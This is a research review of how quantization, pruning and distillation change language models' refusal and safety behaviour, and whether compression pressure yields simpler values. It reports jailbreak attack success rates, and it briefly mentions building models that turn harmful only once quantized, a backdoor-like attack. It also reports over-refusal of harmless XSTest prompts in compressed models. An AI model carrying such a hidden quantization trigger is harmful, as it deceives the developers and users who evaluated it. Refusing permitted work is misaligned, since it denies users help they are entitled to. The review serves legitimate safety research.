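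The disturbance stage helped mainly when activations were also quantized. Some of its benefit is not due to extra training, because replacing the last 10 of 110 ordinary training steps with this stage lowered attack success under every kind of disturbance tested. Its mathematical guarantee covers the average over random noise, but a quantized model has one particular pattern of errors. Kaya's experiments showed that such a pattern can shift refusal even when random patterns have almost no effect on average.

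Liu and colleagues chose which layers to change in this stage by disturbing or quantizing each one and measuring the effect on safety. Wanda and the kind of score used in Q-resafe often ranked other layers highest, so a layer that matters for producing refusals isn't necessarily one where small errors are likely to break them. Updating only the sensitive layers didn't consistently help, though. With only the weights at 4 bits, it gave a higher attack success rate than updating all layers (9.0% against 6.7%), but with 4-bit weights and activations, it gave a lower one (12.3% against 14.0%).

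The disturbance stage adds about 13% to the training time and needs a third of the memory of ordinary training. With 4-bit weights, average accuracy on 11 general tasks fell from 65.3% to 62.2% over the two stages. Those tasks don't measure over-refusal, which stronger refusal training could easily increase. A simple alternative is to leave activations at 16 bits, which alone cut the untreated model's attack success from 37.0% to 18.3%, as judged by Llama Guard.

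### Safety examples in calibration data

A remedy that requires fewer resources would be to include harmful requests and refusals in the calibration data. This partly protected the models that Chhabra and Khalili pruned, though perhaps only against the kinds of requests included.

It is not yet known whether calibrating GPTQ and AWQ on refusals would preserve safety better than calibrating them on ordinary text. *Q-resafe* compared harmless with harmful data, but its harmful examples taught the model to comply, and the methods it tested trained on them rather than only using them for calibration. Wee and colleagues show that ordinary text can preserve some safety if the quantizer is given a different objective, but they don't show whether refusals would work better.

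A useful test would compare GPTQ models calibrated separately on web text, harmless chats and refusals, with several random samples of each. The harmless chats are important because refusals also introduce the chat format, which might explain any benefit. Hong and colleagues found that the choice of sample can change a quantized model's scores, so several samples are necessary.

### Whether developers test the builds they publish

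Ferrara writes that developers evaluate models at full precision, assume the results also cover compressed builds, and rarely retest them. This is one researcher's account rather than a survey, so it doesn't establish how common the practice is. He recommends that safety evaluations state the precision and configuration tested, which would take little effort and let users check whether the results apply to their copy.

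A developer can test every official build but can't test all the copies that other people make. Training a model to run at 4 bits reduces this problem if the developer evaluates and releases that same 4-bit version. If the developer evaluates only a 16-bit version, the 4-bit version remains untested, as does any copy that someone else converts to another format. People can also deliberately exploit rounding by building a model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once quantized.

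Whoever makes the final compressed copy can best test it, but may have little time or computing power. The quickest useful check is to send the same harmful and harmless requests to the original model and the copy and compare the replies. Ferrara argues that retesting should also include open-ended writing in several languages, because short questions can miss stereotypes. In his tests, asking models to reason before answering roughly halved stereotyping in some model families and made no difference in others, so developers would need to test this remedy on each model.

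## What compression can show about simpler values

Compression experiments might also help with a more theoretical question. Some alignment researchers suspect that AI systems under pressure to represent the world compactly will end up with simple values, such as one quantity to maximize in place of many separate concerns. If compression applies similar pressure, compressed builds could give an early look at the result. The argument runs as follows:

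- Limited capacity favors dispositions with short descriptions.
- Compression reduces a model's capacity.
- The dispositions that survive compression are therefore the ones that such pressure favors.

It is uncertain whether a system that describes the world more compactly also has simpler values. A physicist who learns a more compact theory of physics doesn't want fewer things as a result, and a system could use the capacity it saves for more complicated goals.

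### Description length

The description length of a rule is the number of bits it takes to state it. Suppose a model has to decide in 1,000 situations whether to share personal information. The general rule "keep it private" takes 100 bits to state and gives the right answer in 980 of them. The other 20 are exceptions, such as medical emergencies. Identifying one situation among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the rule with all its exceptions takes about 300 bits. With only 150 bits available, the best choice is to keep the rule and five exceptions. Simplification should therefore remove exceptions but keep the rule, and the model should then apply the rule to the lost exceptions.

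Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, apply this kind of accounting to a model's weights. A computer has to store the weights only precisely enough to keep the model's loss from rising by more than some tolerance $\epsilon$. To leading order, this takes

$$\lambda \log_2 \frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

bits, where $\lambda$, the learning coefficient, is small when many nearby settings of the weights work equally well. Take a model with two weights and a tolerance of 1/256. If both weights matter in the usual way, $\lambda$ is 1 and the description takes about 8 bits. If one weight has no effect, $\lambda$ is 1/2 and 4 bits are enough.

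They tested this on checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. For each checkpoint, they found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 and compared it with an estimate of $\lambda$. The two rose together almost linearly over much of training ($R^2$ = 0.98), though the fits leave out some checkpoints.

This is the strongest argument for treating compression experiments as evidence about simplicity. If a simple solution is one that many settings of the weights can produce, then tolerance to rounding measures simplicity. But $\lambda$ describes the whole model, so it can't show whether a particular value is simple. It also measures how simply the weights implement a behavior, which may have little to do with how briefly a person could describe that behavior.

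### Robustness to noise

The better rounding and pruning methods are designed to keep each layer's output on some sample text close to the original, including any exceptions to a rule. Neither kind of method is designed to find a shorter rule. A behavior survives if it tolerates the remaining errors, which depends on how the model stores it.

Suppose one channel carries a simple rule with a signal of 1, and compression adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise reverses the rule about 16% of the time. Suppose also that 100 channels each carry a signal of 1 for a complicated exception. Their signals add up to 100, while the total of their independent noise has a standard deviation of only about 10, so the noise almost never reverses the exception.

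The panda experiment described earlier shows that this can happen with a real preference. "Prefer pandas" is equally short whether a model learned it from number sequences or from ordinary text, but 4-bit rounding changed the preference substantially only when the model had learned it from numbers.

The best evidence against the argument comes from damaging models at random. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight chat models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights in seven ways. Four were random (adding noise, zeroing weights, silencing neurons and removing layers), and three were compression methods (Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ). On 16 tasks with short answers, the order in which a model's abilities failed under compression had a median correlation of 0.875 with the order under random damage.

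The same held for single facts. Whether a fact survived random damage predicted whether it survived compression, with correlations of 0.69 for Wanda, 0.71 for SparseGPT and 0.58 for GPTQ. Adding random noise to weights doesn't shorten their description, yet it removes much of what compression removes. So surviving compression is mostly evidence that something is robust to damage in general.

Decision margins explain much of the order. If an answer survives while its margin exceeds the disturbance, and if the strength of the damage grows with the variance of the disturbance, a task's fragility $n$ should depend on its typical margin $\mu$ as

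$$n \propto \mu^{-2}.$$

A task with half the margin then fails four times as fast. The exponents Wang and Bagci fitted had a median of −1.95, though they did not plan this analysis in advance.

Some of the results contradict the idea that short rules last longest. The capitals of well-known countries, which no rule can generate, survived longest. In all 20 combinations of model and damage tested, addition became more fragile with each extra number in the sum, even though the rule for adding stays the same.

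### Do exceptions disappear first?

The clearest case of a model losing exceptions while keeping the rule comes from image recognition. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) trained a model on photographs, 10% of which had random labels that the model could learn only by memorizing them as exceptions. They then split some weight matrices into directions and deleted those that mattered least to the loss averaged over many images. A direction that stores one false label has little effect on that average, even if it matters a great deal for that image.

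| Model | False labels reproduced (%) | True label given for those images (%) | Accuracy on new images (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the edit | 81.6 | 10.5 | 67.0 |
| Least important directions deleted | 3.5 | 66.5 | 71.7 |
| Low-rank factorization of the same layers | 3.5 | 58.9 | 67.8 |

For most of the falsely labeled images, the model went back to the label the general rule gives, as the description-length example predicts. Plain low-rank factorization, an ordinary compression method, did nearly as well. But the researchers had searched for the layers where the edit worked best, and the exceptions they planted had nothing in common with one another. Exceptions to a value often share something, such as arising in an emergency.

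In a language model with 7 billion weights, a similar edit kept 95% to 106% of the original scores on logical reasoning, 66% to 74% on arithmetic, 74% to 86% on recalling facts and 3% to 16% on reciting memorized text. Among facts, accuracy fell most on rare kinds, including a 78% drop on the names of companies' chief executives. In one math problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized sums or may use narrow, specialized directions to calculate them. A rule that people can state briefly may therefore be complicated to represent in the model's weights, and the same could be true of a value like "be honest".

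Ordinary compression also tends to remove rare items first, much as Hooker and colleagues found with image classifiers. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) likened what a language model learns to grammatical rules plus memorized exceptions, and found that rare words seemed to suffer more as pruning increased. In Wang and Bagci's tests, all eight models failed earlier on capitals that pretraining text mentions less often together with their countries. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, that capital was more common than the correct one in 62% to 100% of cases.

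A rare fact isn't necessarily an exception, though. Canberra is an exception to the rough rule that a country's capital is its largest city, while a small country's capital may be rarely mentioned and still fit the rule. Comparing capitals that fit the rule with equally common ones that don't would separate the effect of being rare from the effect of being an exception.

#### Refusal as a rule with exceptions

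For refusal, the nearest thing to such a test is XSTest. A crude rule would refuse anything that sounds dangerous, and the harmless prompts with alarming words are the exceptions. If compression simplified refusal in this way, a model would refuse more of the harmless prompts and go on refusing the harmful ones. Xu and colleagues ran XSTest on ten models with quantized key–value caches:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused, 16 / 3 / 2 bits (%) | Refusals of harmful prompts lost, 3 / 2 bits (%) |
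| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6 / 30.4 / 85.2 | 6.8 / 46.8 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 12.0 / 22.4 / 82.4 | 2.2 / 31.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.0 / 4.8 / 74.8 | 20.8 / 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 17.2 / 58.0 / 82.4 | 30.6 / 66.1 |

At 3 bits, Llama and Mistral-Small fit the prediction. Mixtral refused fewer harmful prompts without refusing more harmless ones. DeepSeek also refused fewer harmful prompts, but it refused more harmless ones too. At 2 bits, all ten models showed both changes. Xu and colleagues interpret this as the models losing the ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

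At 2 bits, Llama refused 85.2% of the harmless prompts but at most 56% of the harmful ones, and the other nine models also refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. A rule about danger wouldn't produce this pattern. The test may have counted gibberish as refusal on harmless prompts and as compliance on harmful ones. If so, the same scoring could explain part of Llama's apparent simplification at 3 bits, where its perplexity was already high.

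Rounding the weights doesn't shift models in a common direction either. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), small models refused an average of 18.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But the rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Supporters of the argument could call both changes simplification, because "answer everything" is as short a rule as "refuse anything alarming". Researchers testing the argument therefore have to state in advance which rule they expect.

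The test would also need several levels of compression, random noise of the same size as a control, and exceptions that match the ordinary cases in frequency and in the original model's margins. The results would indicate simplification if exceptions failed at milder levels than ordinary cases, the model then followed the general rule rather than answering at random, and both happened more under compression than under noise. No published study seems to have done this for a value.

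### Refusal and values

Such a test would also have to measure more than refusal, which is a trained response to one kind of request. A value guides many kinds of choices, so a model that cared about preventing harm would also warn users about dangers, choose safer code and avoid harmful steps when working as an agent.

Quantization lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with the jailbreaks by 10.3 points. When Kaya started each reply with "Sure, here is", the drop was only 1.3 points, which chance could explain. Quantization therefore seems to have changed how the model begins a reply more than its underlying tendency to avoid harm.

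Scores for moral judgment and moral choice can also diverge, as they did in the Llama model that von Rad and colleagues pruned by half. If one underlying value had become simpler, the two scores would be more likely to change together.

### Distillation as a closer test

Distillation comes closer to the conditions in the argument because a small student has to relearn the behavior with fewer weights. That training can find a shorter solution, which rounding can't. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) tracked the complexity of small networks as they learned arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. Complexity rose while the networks memorized examples and fell as they learned the general rule. Without regularization, which discourages complicated solutions, the networks stayed complex and never generalized.

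But the training data can produce the same result as limited capacity. Even a large student may learn "keep it private" without the exception for medical emergencies if the teacher's replies never involve one, while a small student may keep the exception if the replies involve many. In the elasticity theory of Ji and colleagues, what survives also depends on the amount of data, not on simplicity.

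Researchers could separate the effects of capacity and data by training students of several sizes from random weights on the same text. If only the smaller students failed to learn the exceptions and applied the general rule instead, limited capacity would be the likely cause. That would be much better evidence for the argument than any result from rounding or pruning.

### From small models to large ones

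Most of the experiments used small models, and size changes how much a model loses. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, studied more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints and found that models lost more when they were smaller or had trained on more text. The paper's 2024 preprint gives a formula for the increase in loss, fitted to Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights:

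$$\Delta L = 0.017\,\frac{D^{0.525}}{N^{0.226}\,P^{5.50}},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $N$ the number of weights and $P$ the number of bits per weight. Going from 4 bits to 3 makes the damage almost five times as large. Ten times as many weights make up for only about 2.7 times as much text. If developers increase both tenfold, the damage roughly doubles, so larger models aren't automatically safer to compress.

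The formula also bears on the premise that compression reduces capacity. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a model barely damaged by rounding has not yet made use of the extra precision. Rounding such a model mostly removes unused capacity and puts little pressure on its values. It should put more pressure on the values of heavily trained models, which are the ones people use.

However, the amount of text may not be the cause. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* points to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In SmolLM3, the damage from 4-bit rounding stayed roughly level for about ten trillion tokens, then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. In a controlled experiment, copies of a model with 160 million weights were trained on very different amounts of text, up to 100 billion tokens, but showed similar damage once the learning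 rate had fallen. The scaling formula also comes from models trained on at most 206 billion tokens, so its forecasts for 100 trillion tokens extrapolate to almost 500 times as much text.

The order in which tasks fail under compression may carry over to larger models better than the amount of loss. On tasks with short answers, Qwen2.5-32B failed in nearly the same order as the smaller Qwen2.5 models (a correlation of 0.90). On longer tasks such as coding and written reasoning, only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their place in the order, and under GPTQ the orders in different models were almost uncorrelated (0.095). None of these studies of size measured refusal or values. A larger model also has more room for exceptions, so a value that loses its exceptions in a model with 3 billion weights might keep them in one with 300 billion.
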